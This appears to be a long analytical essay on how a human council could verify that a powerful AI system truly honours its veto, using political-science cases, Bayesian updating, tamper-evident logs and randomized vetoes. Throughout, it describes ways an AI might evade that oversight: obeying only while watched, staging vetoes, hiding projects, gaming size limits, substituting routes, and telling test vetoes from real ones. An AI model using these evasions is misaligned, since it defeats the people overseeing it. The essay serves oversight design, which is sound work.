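The same disagreement appears in the debate about advanced AI. Some people hope that AI systems will need property rights and the rule of law to deal with each other, and that the same rules will keep people safe. Yudkowsky and Soares reject this hope in *Won’t AIs need the rule of law?*, an online supplement to their book on the dangers of superhuman AI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

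People who hold this view doubt that there will be many AI systems of similar ability, since one might gain a decisive lead or several might merge. Even if many systems respect each other's property, they could agree on rules that leave people out. One AI system would have no reason to distrust another for taking things from humans, just as nobody considers a farmer a thief for taking eggs from his hens. AI systems might also be able to inspect each other's minds for honesty, or jointly build a new system that they both trust. People could not take part in such deals, because they couldn't tell a trustworthy design from one that would cheat them.

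Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city whose laws give most of the property to mice and require the human residents to obey the mice's decisions. They predict that the humans would end up with nearly all the power, though they can't say when or how. The example illustrates the realist point, but it assumes that the weaker party has nothing to offer and cannot retaliate. The main dispute is whether people would be in that position.

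In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the legal scholar Salib and the philosopher Goldstein (2026) argue that people could have something to offer for a long time. They propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. Like the realist, they start from a situation in which each side has reason to attack the other. If neither attacks, each gets a payoff of 3,000. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 5,000 and the victim nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up worse off than if they had stayed at peace.

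A contract not to attack would be useless, because no court would survive to enforce it. But courts could enforce small contracts, such as computing power in return for a vaccine. Suppose each exchange is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned more than the 5,000 it could have taken by attacking. Peaceful trade then becomes a stable outcome, but mutual attack is also stable, because a side that expects an attack does best to attack too. Salib and Goldstein, like Weingast, therefore see law as a signal that helps the parties settle on the better outcome.

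The result depends on the parties being patient. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, which is valuing later gains less than earlier ones, and remark that including it would generally just require more exchanges. That is true only if the discount is tiny. If each exchange is worth δ times as much as the one before, trading forever is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. A party that discounts by even 0.1% per exchange would gain at most 3,000 from trade, however long it lasted. These numbers are only illustrative, and larger gains from each exchange would make the condition easier to meet. But an AI system that is impatient, or that expects trade to end soon, might still prefer to attack.

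AI systems could benefit from trading with people even if they became better than people at every task. A system short of computing power might hire people to maintain its servers instead of using computing power that could go toward its own goals. This argument fails if people also need the scarce resource. A system short of energy would do better to take the energy that keeps people alive than to trade with them. Salib and Goldstein accept that a system powerful enough to have nothing to fear or gain from people would have no incentive to cooperate. So they agree with Yudkowsky and Soares about the extreme case, but disagree about how far AI systems could advance before reaching it.

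Their argument offers less support for the council's veto than for trade. They doubt that people would keep a promise not to shut AI systems down, because such a right helps one side only by making the other worse off. By the same reasoning, the AI system loses something each time the council vetoes a project it wanted, and gains nothing in return. It would have a reason to obey only if defying the veto risked something it valued more, such as its trade with people. Drafters could make that link explicit, for example with a rule that suspends every supply contract if the system builds after a veto.

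Salib and Goldstein also reply to the claim that law is irrelevant. They argue that a judge is unlikely to ignore written law just because she thinks a different rule would serve humanity better, and that companies and police officers also act on what the law says. This is a good reply about human conduct, but it is less reassuring about a single AI system that plans and builds its own projects, because such a system can break a rule without the cooperation of a judge or police officer.

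### A good record made under human leverage

Suppose the AI system has obeyed a dozen vetoes, and each time the council could have shut down most of its construction equipment. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument implies that this record is almost no evidence of what the system will do once the council loses that power. A system that meant to respect the veto permanently would have obeyed all twelve, but so would one that was waiting until it could safely ignore them. A later section discusses this second possibility.

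Salib and Goldstein give more reason to value the record. If the system obeyed because trade with people was worth more to it than any of the twelve projects, it should keep obeying while that remains true. Repeated dealings can also build trust, which matters when each side's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. But their argument supports a forecast only under similar incentives, so the record would lose much of its value if the system stopped needing what people sell.

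A third possibility, which neither argument relies on, is that the system may obey because it wants to keep the agreement, even when it could break it without punishment. Salib and Goldstein mention a proposal by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues to train AI systems to want to follow the law, and contrast it with their own reliance on outside incentives. A system trained successfully in this way would keep honouring vetoes after people had lost their leverage. But while the council could still punish a breach, the system's log would look the same as that of one that obeyed only to avoid punishment.

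The council should therefore record how much leverage it had at each veto, as well as whether the system obeyed. If it could halt 90% of the system's construction in the first year and only 15% in the fifth, vetoes obeyed in the fifth year would be better evidence of how the system would act in the sixth than any number of obeyed vetoes from the first. The 15% estimate would itself be uncertain, since the system might have ways to keep building that the council's engineers had missed, or might be deterred by sanctions that the council had not counted.

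## What a log of vetoes can and cannot show

The council may influence what the AI system proposes without ever casting a veto, because the system may hold back projects it expects the council to reject. A count of vetoes can also make the council look stronger than it is, if the system submits a few projects it doesn't care about and the council vetoes only those.

### Why an effective veto may go unused

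The political scientist Carl Friedrich described the "rule of anticipated reactions" in 1937. A two-step game shows how it applies to a veto. The AI system proposes a dam of height h. The council then accepts the dam or vetoes it, and a veto leaves the valley as it is.

Suppose the system wants a dam 100 metres high and the council would prefer 20. The council accepts a proposal if it is at least as close to 20 metres as what is already there. If s is the height of any existing dam, the council accepts when

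|h − 20| ≤ |s − 20|

With no existing dam, s is 0 and the council accepts anything up to 40 metres. A system with this information proposes 40, and the council agrees. The log contains one submission and one approval, although the dam would have been 60 metres higher without the veto.

Now suppose the system would ignore a veto and the council knows it. The system proposes 100 metres. The council would gain nothing by objecting, and would look powerless when the system built the dam anyway, so it approves the proposal. The log again contains one submission and one approval. To tell the two cases apart, an auditor would have to know what the system would have proposed without taking the council into account.

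The outcome also depends on what a veto would leave in place, and so on who can change that beforehand. If the valley already has a 10-metre dam, the council refuses anything above 30 metres. But if the system first lets the old dam fall into ruin, it can get 40 metres approved. *The Presidential Veto*, Cameron's review of research on US presidents, gives a real example of such a change. The CIA had used waterboarding at President George W. Bush's direction. When Congress passed a ban in 2008, Bush vetoed it, so the practice remained available.

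The council will veto the AI system's proposal only if the system misjudges what the council will accept or has a reason to provoke a veto. Suppose the system is unsure whether the council's limit is 40 metres or 30, values each metre equally, and gets nothing from a vetoed dam. Proposing 30 is safe. If p is the chance that the limit is 40, proposing 40 is worth 40p on average, which beats 30 only if p is above 0.75. At p = 0.9 the system proposes 40, and the council vetoes about one such proposal in ten. A system that could predict every decision would never receive an unwanted veto, however much the council's power limited its plans.

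### Presidential vetoes

Congress and the president play a version of this game. Congress proposes a bill and the president signs or vetoes it, though Congress can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Neither side is far stronger than the other, so this case favours the veto holder more than the council's would. Cameron explains that a veto normally requires both a policy disagreement and some uncertainty, usually about what the president will accept.

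Presidents cast 434 vetoes between 1945 and 1992, rejecting about 2% of the bills that Congress passed. But for very important bills, when the opposing party controlled Congress, the rate was as high as 20%. The average over all bills therefore hides how often presidents used the veto when they disagreed with Congress about important bills.

A raw count can also exaggerate a president's influence, since many vetoes concern trivial bills. In June 1947 Harry Truman vetoed the Taft-Hartley Act, one of the century's most important labour laws. A week later he vetoed a bill for the benefit of the legal guardian of one child, Hunter Hoagland. Congress overrode the first veto within three days but let the second stand. Of the two, only the Hoagland veto would appear in a list of successful vetoes. Grover Cleveland cast 304 vetoes in his first term, but most denied benefits to individual veterans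 who did not qualify.

Changes in a bill's text are often better evidence of influence. If Congress passes a new version of a vetoed bill, researchers can compare the two versions, because the same law would stay in force if neither were enacted. *Cameron*, adambrown.info's notes on Cameron's book *Veto Bargaining* (2000), reports that Congress made some concession in 80% of the bills it passed again. Presidents also won concessions by threatening a veto, and a list of vetoes omits every threat that worked.

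Nobody has directly measured how far Congress adjusts bills before any veto threat. Every president has had the veto, so there is no president without it for comparison. Cameron suggests using differences between US states, or a theory good enough to predict what Congress would otherwise have passed. The council would have a similar problem unless somebody recorded what the AI system planned before the agreement took effect.

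Congress may pass a popular bill because it expects the president to veto it and wants voters to blame him, so not every veto results from a misjudgement. Researchers usually cite George H. W. Bush's veto of a family and medical leave bill as the classic case. Gilmour's *Sequential Veto Bargaining and Blame Game Politics as Explanations of Presidential Vetoes* proposes detecting such vetoes by asking what people expected when the bill passed. If everyone was sure the president would veto it, uncertainty can't explain the veto.

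An AI system could do the same with a cheap rail line that would pass through a cemetery. If the council refused it, the system would lose little, and the public might start to see the council as an obstacle. The log would contain a veto the system had obeyed. A later section discusses systems that obey vetoes for show when doing so loses them little.

### Projects that never reach the council

A log of decisions also omits whatever never came up for decision. In "Two Faces of Power" (1962), the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz criticised colleagues who measured power by asking who won recorded disputes. They argued that people also exercise power by keeping questions that could harm them off the agenda. They imagined a professor who plans to attack a university policy at a faculty meeting but stays silent. He may fear seeming disloyal, expect no one to support him, or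 believe that the university would shelve his proposal. The minutes would record no dispute in any of these cases.

It is hard to find evidence of something that didn't happen, and a researcher who treats every silence as proof of hidden power can never be proved wrong. *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) raises the further objection that Bachrach and Baratz do not separate covert control by particular people from a more general bias in how an institution works. The two call for different remedies. If the AI system concealed a port from the council, inspectors could look for the port. If the agreement's size limit left out a hundred small wells that together drained a river, the inspectors would find no breach, and the parties would have to change the limit.

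Comparison can provide some evidence. In *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), Matthew Crenson studied two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana. East Chicago adopted controls on air pollution in 1949, but Gary, where U.S. Steel dominated the economy, did so only in 1962. Crenson argued that the company's reputation for power had delayed action in Gary, even though the company did little openly to oppose controls. His explanation is plausible, but people in Gary may also have cared more about keeping jobs at the mill.

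For the council, this means looking outside the log. An auditor could ask engineers which projects they would have expected in a region, then investigate why the system never proposed the missing ones. A missing dam might reflect the council's influence, while a missing flood barrier might mean that the system gave no weight to the people the barrier would have protected. The engineers could not supply such a list if they were unable to come up with the system's best ideas themselves.

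### How much each entry should change our minds

Bayes' rule shows how much a record of vetoes should change someone's confidence that the right is honoured. The probabilities below are invented, and the method is useful mainly because people have to state their probabilities to use it.

Suppose an observer starts at 50% that the AI system honours the veto, with a sham as the only alternative. She thinks that a year without vetoes has a probability of 0.6 if the right is honoured, since the council would probably object to something in the other cases. Under a sham she puts it at 0.95, because a council that expects the system to ignore it rarely bothers to object. After one year without a veto, her confidence should be

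(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.39

or 39%. The empty year counts against the system, but only mildly.

In the second year, the council vetoes a port that the system badly wanted, and the system abandons it. The observer gives this a probability of 0.3 if the right is honoured and 0.03 if it is a sham. Starting from 39%, her confidence becomes

(0.39 × 0.3) / (0.39 × 0.3 + 0.61 × 0.03) ≈ 0.86

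or 86%. The port has far more effect than the empty year because it is ten times as likely under one explanation as under the other. An empty year is fairly likely under both.

These results depend heavily on what the observer assumes about the system. If it can predict the council almost perfectly, an honoured veto might also produce an empty year with probability 0.95, and her confidence would stay at 50%. An empty column is therefore weaker evidence when the system is more capable.

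Multiplying the same probabilities over five empty years would reduce her confidence from 50% to about 9%, but this would overstate the evidence because the years are not independent. If the first year was empty because the system had learned the council's preferences, the next four would probably be empty for the same reason and would add almost no evidence.

The port is weaker evidence if a sham could easily produce the same result. A system hoping to gain people's trust might give up one valuable port to build ten others later. If the observer raised the probability of this from 0.03 to 0.15, her confidence after the second year would be about 56% instead of 86%. The calculation also assumes that the system wanted the port and has really given it up, and an ordinary list of vetoes records neither fact.

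### Four ways to count the same court's changes

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's record looks different depending on whether the count starts with draft or final applications. The court approves nearly every final application, but it changes many of them at the draft stage. Walton (2013) told the Senate in July of that year that the court had only recently begun to track how often it sought more information or modified the government's terms, nearly 35 years after the law it operates under was passed.

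Since 2015, a US law has required the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts to publish yearly figures. Its count includes drafts the government dropped after learning the court would refuse them. The table shows this count beside two others.

| Count | What counts as a change | Share changed or refused |
|---|---|---|
| Final applications for electronic surveillance, 2025, from the Department of Justice | Changes to the proposed order after the final application | 3% |
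| Surveillance and search applications including drafts, 2025, from the Administrative Office | Changes to the proposed order, and full or partial refusals | 39% |
| The same kinds of application, 2024, from the Administrative Office | The same | 26% |
| All matters over three months in 2013, from Walton | Changes to the authority granted or to the information supplied | 24.4% |

The figures for 2013 and 2024 look similar but measure different things. If a judge's questions led the government to add facts showing why it suspects someone, Walton would count that as a change, but the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts would count it only if the proposed order also changed. The Administrative Office's figure may therefore understate the court's influence.

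The rise from 26% to 39% in one year is also hard to interpret. The judges may have become stricter, or the government may have sent them weaker drafts. If the drafts were weaker, the court could have changed more of them without gaining any influence over what the government finally did.

The Administrative Office also counts a new reporting requirement and a shorter period of surveillance as one modification each, though an agency might hardly notice an extra report but badly need the lost months. To tell whether the court had taken away something valuable, a researcher would need the draft, the final order, and some evidence of why the government wanted the original terms.

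Counts of drafts still omit requests that officials never write down. Stricter recording could make such requests more common, because it would give officials a reason to settle disputes before putting anything on paper.

### Consultations on mines and gas fields

Consultations with indigenous peoples about mines and gas fields have a different weakness, because the government often controls which communities take part. Under Convention 169 of the International Labour Organization, adopted in 1989 and accepted by both Bolivia and Peru, states must consult indigenous peoples about projects that could affect them. But LatinNews' *Gap between prior consultation and right to veto* points out that the convention gives indigenous peoples no veto.

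Researchers disagree about how to judge these consultations, partly because people want different things from them. Zaremberg and Torres Wong explain in *Participation on the Edge* that some environmental groups see consultation as a way to stop damaging projects. By that standard, the obvious question is whether a consultation has ever stopped one. A community that wanted a new pipeline route or a share of the revenue might consider a consultation successful even if the project went ahead.

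In *Unfulfilled promises of the consultation approach*, Flemmer and Schilling‐Vacaflor (2016) concluded that effective indigenous participation was seriously limited in early state-led consultations in Bolivia and Peru. Torres Wong, who has studied conflicts over extraction in the region, argues that social mobilisation, not consultation, is the most effective way to prevent extraction on fragile indigenous land. If she is right, someone looking for stopped projects should study protests and blockades as well as consultation minutes.

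The minutes can also overstate how many communities agree, because they leave out opponents who were never consulted. According to *Environmental Violence Engaged*, states have prevented communities from taking part, especially where they expected opposition. Other communities have refused to be consulted because they were disillusioned with the process.

Suppose a mining programme affects 100 communities, of which 60 would agree to it and 40 would object. The government invites 55 of the 60 to consultations but only ten of the 40, and five of those ten refuse. The record then contains 60 consultations, of which 55, or 92%, ended in agreement, although only 60% of the affected communities would agree to the programme.

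Officials can get this result without openly refusing a consultation. In Bolivia, Colombia and Peru, state officials have denied that projects would affect indigenous land, which removes the duty to consult anyone. An AI system could do the same to the council by defining a dam's affected area to exclude the villages downstream. An auditor who checked only the consultations that took place would find no fault.

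A weak procedural right may even leave the people who hold it worse off. *Rethinking the consultation-conflict link*, which examines Bolivia's gas sector, argues that narrow consultations suppressed conflict in the short term by limiting opportunities to mobilise against projects. It also found that consultations could make conflicts worse, because people used them to negotiate wider grievances. Neither result proves that the state acted in bad faith. But if protest is what stops projects, a calm consultation that ends in agreement could be a sign that people have lost influence.

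Because a duty to consult does not give a community a veto, a state does not breach it merely by letting a mine go ahead over the community's objections. A fairer test is whether the objections changed anything the government or the company cared about, such as the site, the water supply or the division of profits. To apply this test, researchers need the plan from before the consultation.

### What a useful log would contain

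These cases suggest that the council should log each project from the first plan until well after the decision. The examples below are for a dam.

| Entry | Example | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions before the proposal | A 10-metre dam in working order | Whether the system made a refusal more costly for the council |
| First version submitted | A dam 100 metres high | How far the final plan differs from what the system wanted |
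| Withdrawn and revised drafts | Cut to 60 metres after questions about a village | Whether the council has influence without casting vetoes |
| Forecast of the council's decision | The system expected approval with 90% confidence | Whether it submitted the project in order to be refused |
| Value of the project to the system | Second of its 40 projects that year | Whether obeying a veto cost it anything |
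| Later conduct | No work after one, five and ten years | Whether it abandoned the project or only postponed it |

The value recorded for a project is the hardest entry to trust. A system could exaggerate what it gave up to get more credit for obeying vetoes. The council could ask it to rank its projects before announcing any vetoes, but the system could still put a project near the top simply because it expected a veto.

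The ranking would be more reliable if a system lost something by submitting a false one. Suppose steel is scarce and the agreement allocates it in the order of the ranking, before the council votes. If the steel for a vetoed project then stays in storage for a year, a system that ranks a worthless rail line first has less steel for the dam that is its real priority. This works only if the system is short of steel and has no hidden supply.

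A system's reaction to a veto is also evidence of how much it wanted what was vetoed, since people usually fight harder for what they value. According to Cameron, Congress tried to override about half of the postwar vetoes it could override, but about 80% of those on important bills when the president's opponents were in control. An AI system that appealed against a veto and offered concessions would seem to care more about the project than one that dropped it the same day. But a system could also stage an appeal, so the effort is better evidence if it used up something the system needed.

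The log should also track each vetoed project for years, because a system expected to run for centuries loses little by waiting five years for a new council before trying again. Each project needs a series of inspection dates, and the log should note any later project that serves the same purpose. The next section covers how to detect such workarounds. No fixed period proves that the system has given up a project, but a dam still unbuilt after ten years, despite several good opportunities to build it, is better evidence than one unbuilt after ten weeks.

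### Who keeps the log

A complete log is of little use if the bound party can change it. The surveillance court partly guards against this by keeping its own records. Walton explained that it retains the staff lawyer's written analysis and the judge's notes for every application, so a judge who later considers a renewal can see what worried the previous judge. But the court relies on the government for much of its information about what happens after an approval. Its rules require the government to tell the court immediately when it discovers that someone has gone beyond an order. A breach that the government fails to notice, or chooses to hide, may never reach the court's files.

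The government also influences what the public can read. The Administrative Office's report for 2024 first appeared with some figures blacked out because the Justice Department had advised that they were classified. The *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities* page records that the office restored them in June 2025, after the executive branch stopped treating them as classified. There may have been good security reasons for the delay, but the party under supervision decided when the public could see those figures.

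For the council's log, a mathematical check can make secret changes easier to detect. Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta described a method of this kind in 1991. It uses a hash function H, which turns a text of any length into a short code and gives a different code if even one letter changes. The log-keeper calculates the code for each entry from that entry and the code before it:

cₙ = H(cₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

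If the council prints the latest code in a newspaper every week, nobody can quietly alter an entry from last year, because the alteration would change every later code and the result would no longer match the newspaper. This protects entries only after someone has made them, so it can't prove that the first version was honest or that the system entered every project. A system able to find a weakness in the hash function might defeat the check, which is a reason to keep paper copies too.

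To find projects missing from the log, inspectors need other evidence, such as satellite images, cement delivery records and reports from residents. They can then check whether each large construction site has an entry. A site without one would reveal a breach that inspectors could not find by reviewing the log alone.

### The record-keeping duty in the EU AI Act

European law already requires some AI systems to keep logs, but for a different purpose. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use to select job applicants, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records are meant to help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it works in use.

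The duty does not apply yet. It was due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for those systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026) reported that the amendment took effect on 27 July.

Article 12 is most specific about systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Their logs must contain the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. An inspector could find out who checked a match, but Article 12 does not expressly require a record of whether they rejected it, whether the police dropped the suspect, or whether officers ran the search again with another photograph.

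The Act also requires the provider and the organisation using the system to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise, and to give regulators access in certain circumstances. Six months may be enough to investigate why a system rejected a job applicant. But if an AI system agreed to give up a dam and then started building it in the seventh month, the company that ran the system could already have lawfully deleted the record of the veto.

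## Tests of whether the holder's decision changes the outcome

Even a complete log covers only what happened. If the council vetoed a dam and the valley is still dry five years later, nobody can tell from the log whether the AI system would have built the dam with the council's approval. A counterfactual test compares the results of the two possible decisions. For a veto, the effect of the decision is

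P(result | the council is made to approve) − P(result | the council is made to veto)

where P is the probability that the result the system wanted comes about. If the system always gets its result after an approval and never after a veto, the effect is 1, or 100 percentage points. If it gets the result equally often either way, the effect is zero, and the system is only performing the right.

The words "made to" matter. Something that neither the council nor the system controls, such as a coin toss, has to fix the decision.

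### Why matching decisions and results can mislead

Suppose that in one year the council approves 30 projects and vetoes ten, and the system builds the 30 and abandons the ten. Every result matches the council's decision, yet the vetoes may have had no effect. Unstable rock under all ten sites, as in the earlier example of the relocated dam, could have given the council a reason to veto the projects and the system a separate reason to drop them. Or the system might have already dropped the projects and then persuaded the council to reject them. The next section covers this kind of influence.

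A coin toss avoids the problem because neither the rock nor the system can affect how the coin lands. On average, the approved and vetoed projects are alike before the toss, so any later difference too large for chance must come from the decision.

### Two hundred proposals and a coin

Suppose the council finds 200 proposals acceptable and vetoes 100 of them at random. It vetoes proposals it objects to as usual and leaves them out of the test. Before the draw, assessors write down the result each project is meant to produce, such as a certain amount of power for a coastal city. The system stops work on all 100 vetoed projects and never carries one out under its original name, so the log shows full compliance with the veto.

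A year later, the assessors find that the intended result exists in 95 of the approved cases and 40 of the vetoed ones. The effect is 0.95 − 0.40, or 55 percentage points. The standard error, which measures how far chance is likely to move this figure, is

√(0.95 × 0.05 / 100 + 0.40 × 0.60 / 100) ≈ 0.054

and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 44 to 66 points. A veto clearly makes a difference, but much less than the log suggests.

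The log records only projects, but the test also needs a record of results, because the system can achieve a vetoed project's result in another way. After a veto of the dam, it might have financed a neighbour's power station, or built twenty small plants that each fell below the size limit. The rate of such workarounds here is 40%, with an interval of about 30% to 50%. Some of the 40 results may have nothing to do with the system, since a town can build its own power station, so inspectors would have to find out who designed and paid for each one. If other people produced ten of them independently, the system's own workaround rate would be 30%.

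Whether a substitute evades the veto also depends on what the council meant to forbid. If it objected to a dam because of one village, it might welcome the same power from a wind farm. A randomly drawn veto has no objection behind it, so the council has to specify in advance what it covers, for example "no dam on this river" or "no new power supply for the smelter". This makes clear which substitutes the system may build and lets inspectors tell a permitted replacement from a workaround.

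### Village councils led by women

India ran a related experiment, though it varied who held an office rather than what the office-holder decided. A constitutional amendment in the early 1990s required the states to reserve a third of village council leaderships for women. Officials listed the councils by an old serial number and reserved every third one. Chattopadhyay and Duflo (*Women as Policy Makers*, 2004) reconstructed the list for Birbhum, a district in West Bengal, and confirmed that officials had followed the rule. The serial numbers were unrelated to what villages needed, so the reserved councils should have resembled the others, and census data suggest that they did.

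Villagers called a council leader (pradhan) who was a cover for someone else a "shadow Pradhan". If every woman in a reserved post had been a front for her husband or a local faction, the reserved councils should have spent their money much as the others did.

Chattopadhyay and Duflo compared public works in 161 councils in Birbhum and 100 in Udaipur, a district in Rajasthan. They inferred what women and men wanted from the complaints each group brought to the council. The table combines their sample sizes with results from two summaries of the study, one by J-PAL, a research centre Duflo co-founded, and one by Innovations for Poverty Action, *The Impact of Women Policy Makers on Public Goods in India*.

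| | Birbhum | Udaipur |
|---|---|---|
| Councils reserved for women | 54 of 161 | 40 of 100 |
| Share of women's complaints that concerned roads | 31% | 13% |
| Share of men's complaints that concerned roads | 25% | 23% |
| Extra drinking-water facilities in reserved councils | 9 | 2.62 |
| Road conditions in reserved councils | 18% better | 8% worse |

The results for roads are the most informative. In Birbhum, where women complained about roads more than men did, the reserved councils' roads were better, while in Udaipur, where women complained less than men, they were worse. If new leaders were simply more energetic, their roads should have been better in both places. Innovations for Poverty Action reports that the researchers also checked whether the women leaders' inexperience, poorer backgrounds or weaker prospects of re-election could explain the results, and found no evidence that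 they did.

Later research makes the conclusion less secure. *New Evidence on the Effects of Randomly Assigned Reservations for Women Leaders*, a preliminary paper by Green, Singh and Sood, used official records and censuses to examine 4,351 councils in Rajasthan. It found no effect on public works large enough to matter, even for drinking water. The same was true when it compared councils reserved for women for four terms in a row with councils reserved in none of those terms. The original study covered only 100 councils in Rajasthan, so chance may have contributed to its result there. But the new data on public works begin in 2011, when village councils were running different programmes, and the new study did not include West Bengal.

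Other studies disagree with each other. According to Green and colleagues, a 2006 survey of 242 villages found that reservations reduced the time people spent fetching water, but in a study of Karnataka only six of 286 comparisons were statistically significant. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about 14. Anyone who tests enough outcomes will find a few apparent effects, so the council's assessors should write down the intended results before the draw.

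A study can find no effect even when women leaders make their own decisions. In *Tokenism or Agency?*, Ban and Rao looked for evidence that women leaders in South India were token appointments and found none, yet Green and colleagues report that the same study found no effect on infrastructure. A capable leader may want the same projects as her predecessor, or have little room to change the budget. Indian council leaders have no veto, and the council decides by majority vote. Drawing vetoes at random rules out the possibility that the two groups wanted the same thing, because the draw forces the decisions to differ.

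The reservations also had little effect after they ended. In *The Limits of Electoral Gender Quotas in Rural Local Bodies*, Karekurve-Ramachandra and Sood (2026) used data from more than 25,000 local bodies to test whether women won unreserved seats more often if those seats had been reserved before. In Rajasthan the effect was zero or negative. In Uttar Pradesh earlier reservation raised women's success rate by one to four percentage points, from a base of 15–19%. So even if a test showed that the council's vetoes mattered while the agreement was in force, the council's influence might not outlast the agreement.

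### Shareholder votes that barely pass

Researchers who cannot assign decisions at random sometimes use votes that were almost tied. *The Vote Is Cast* (Cuñat, Gine and Guadalupe, 2012) examines 3,984 shareholder proposals put to a vote at American companies between 1997 and 2007. Many were proposals to remove takeover defences, which help managers keep their jobs. Most such votes are advisory, so managers can lawfully ignore a proposal that passes.

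Companies implemented 31.1% of the proposals that passed and 3.2% of those that failed, according to figures that Cuñat and colleagues take from Ertimur, Ferri and Stubben. This difference of about 28 points exaggerates the effect of passing, because proposals that pass have more support, which itself puts pressure on managers to act. Companies implemented 78.6% of proposals with at least 90% of the vote but only 23.9% of those with 50–60%.

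A proposal with 50.1% of the vote has almost as much support as one with 49.9%, and the companies involved should be similar too. If small accidents such as turnout decide which of these proposals pass, then passing is close to random. Economists call a comparison of cases just above and just below a threshold a regression discontinuity design. Subtracting 3.2% from 23.9% gives an effect of 20.7 percentage points for proposals near the threshold. This may be somewhat too high, because the 3.2% covers every failed proposal, including those that hardly anyone supported.

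Cuñat and colleagues also found that when a proposal narrowly passed, the company had on average 0.31 fewer takeover defences within two years than if it had narrowly failed, and 0.50 fewer within four. Managers therefore sometimes gave up defences they valued because of a vote they could have ignored, though in most cases they kept them.

Share prices provide a second measure. On the day of the meeting, a company's shares rose by 1.3% more if a proposal narrowly passed than if it narrowly failed. But across all the votes, prices moved no differently after a pass than after a failure. Investors could predict the lopsided votes, so the price had already changed before the meeting. Similarly, if everybody expects a veto from the council, the system may cancel its steel orders weeks beforehand, and a test that starts on the day of the decision would miss that part of the effect.

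### When the bound party influences close votes

The design depends on nobody being able to push a close vote to one side of the passing threshold. Bach and Metzger (2016), in *Are Shareholder Votes Rigged?*, counted shareholder proposals from 2003 to 2016 and found that about 75% more failed by up to one percentage point than passed by the same margin. If nobody influenced the results, the two numbers should be about equal. Company managers can usually watch the votes come in before the meeting and contact shareholders while there is still time. The proposal's supporters often can't see the votes before the meeting. Bach and Metzger estimate that 11% of the proposals that failed by less than ten points would have passed if managers had been unable to affect the result.

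*How Close Are Close Shareholder Votes?* (Bach and Metzger 2019, published version) concludes that researchers cannot routinely use close votes to identify causal effects. Companies whose managers narrowly lost may differ from the rest, for example because those managers cared less about the proposal and would have been more willing to accept it anyway. Cuñat and colleagues found no jump at the threshold in their own data, but about 57% of their proposals date from 2003 or later, the period in which Bach and Metzger detect one.

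The interference is also evidence that the votes matter, because managers would have little reason to win votes that changed nothing. Bach and Metzger report that the interference began only after 2003, when companies started to implement far more of the proposals that passed, and that it appears only on topics managers typically oppose.

For the council, a real draw is therefore safer than a comparison of its own close votes, which the system could influence in the same way. The draw must also come after the system can no longer withdraw a proposal. Cuñat and colleagues excluded managers' proposals because managers may withdraw them up to the day of the meeting and they rarely fail. The Indian method of reserving every third council would also be unsafe, although anyone can check it. If the system could predict that the council would veto every third proposal, it could fill those places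 with expendable projects.

### Small concessions, long delays and spare routes

An average effect of 55 points could come from a system that gives way only on minor projects. Suppose 20 of the 200 proposals are central to the system's plans.

| Proposals | Result exists after approval | Result exists after a veto | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 minor | 85 of 90 | 30 of 90 | 61 points |
| 20 major | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 points |
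| All 200 | 95 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 55 points |

The remedy is to classify the projects before the draw, draw separately within each group, and report each group's effect. The forced ranking described in the previous section, in which a higher rank secures scarce steel, could help classify them. But major projects matter most and are few, so their estimate will be the least precise. With ten major projects, there would be a 5% chance of finding all ten results in place even if vetoes prevented 26% of major results (0.74^10).

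Inspecting too early can also mislead. In the example, 40 of the results existed one year after the veto. If that number rose to 70 after three years and 90 after five, while the figure for approved projects reached 98 and stayed there, the effect would fall from 55 points to 28 and then to eight. A test that ended after one year would have counted projects as prevented when the system had only postponed most of them.

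The repeated inspections proposed for the log would reveal this if inspectors report the effect at each date. An early measurement can also understate the effect, as with the takeover defences, where the difference kept growing for four years. A delay may be valuable in itself, since five extra years could let a village move its cemetery or find a better site for the dam.

A veto is harder to test when the system has arranged several routes to the same result. Suppose it submits a dam, a gas plant and an undersea cable, any one of which would supply the city, and each has an independent 95% chance of working. If the council approves all three, the probability that the city gets power is 1 − 0.05³, or 99.99%. If the council vetoes the dam, the probability is still 1 − 0.05², or 99.75%. The veto's measured effect is about a quarter of a percentage point, even if the system abandons the dam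 completely.

That figure is correct, because vetoing the dam alone achieves almost nothing, but it doesn't show whether the system would respect a veto of the power supply itself. To test that, the council has to draw results instead of individual proposals, and veto the dam, the plant and the cable together. This means fewer draws, since 200 proposals might be routes to only 50 results. It also requires a list of the possible routes to each result, and a far more capable system may use routes that people don't know about. Inspectors could add each workaround to the list, but only after the system has used it once.

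### Recognisable tests and lost projects

A system that could tell which vetoes were random might obey those and work around the genuine ones. Sealing the record of the draw is not enough to prevent this if the system can predict the council's views. Suppose the council would itself reject 20 of 200 proposals, and the draw rejects 18 of the others. A system that predicts the council's view correctly 95% of the time would have predicted approval for about 17 of the 18 proposals vetoed at random, but for only about one of the 20 the council itself rejected. A veto the system did not predict therefore has about a 94% chance of having come from the draw.

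The council can make random vetoes harder to recognise by using the draw only when its members are almost evenly divided, because the system would then be less sure how they would have voted. But the test would then cover only borderline projects, much as the shareholder study covers only close votes, and would give little evidence about a project that the whole council opposes. A test veto should also bind the system as firmly as any other, so that obeying it means losing a project. A later section discusses whether conduct in a test predicts conduct elsewhere.

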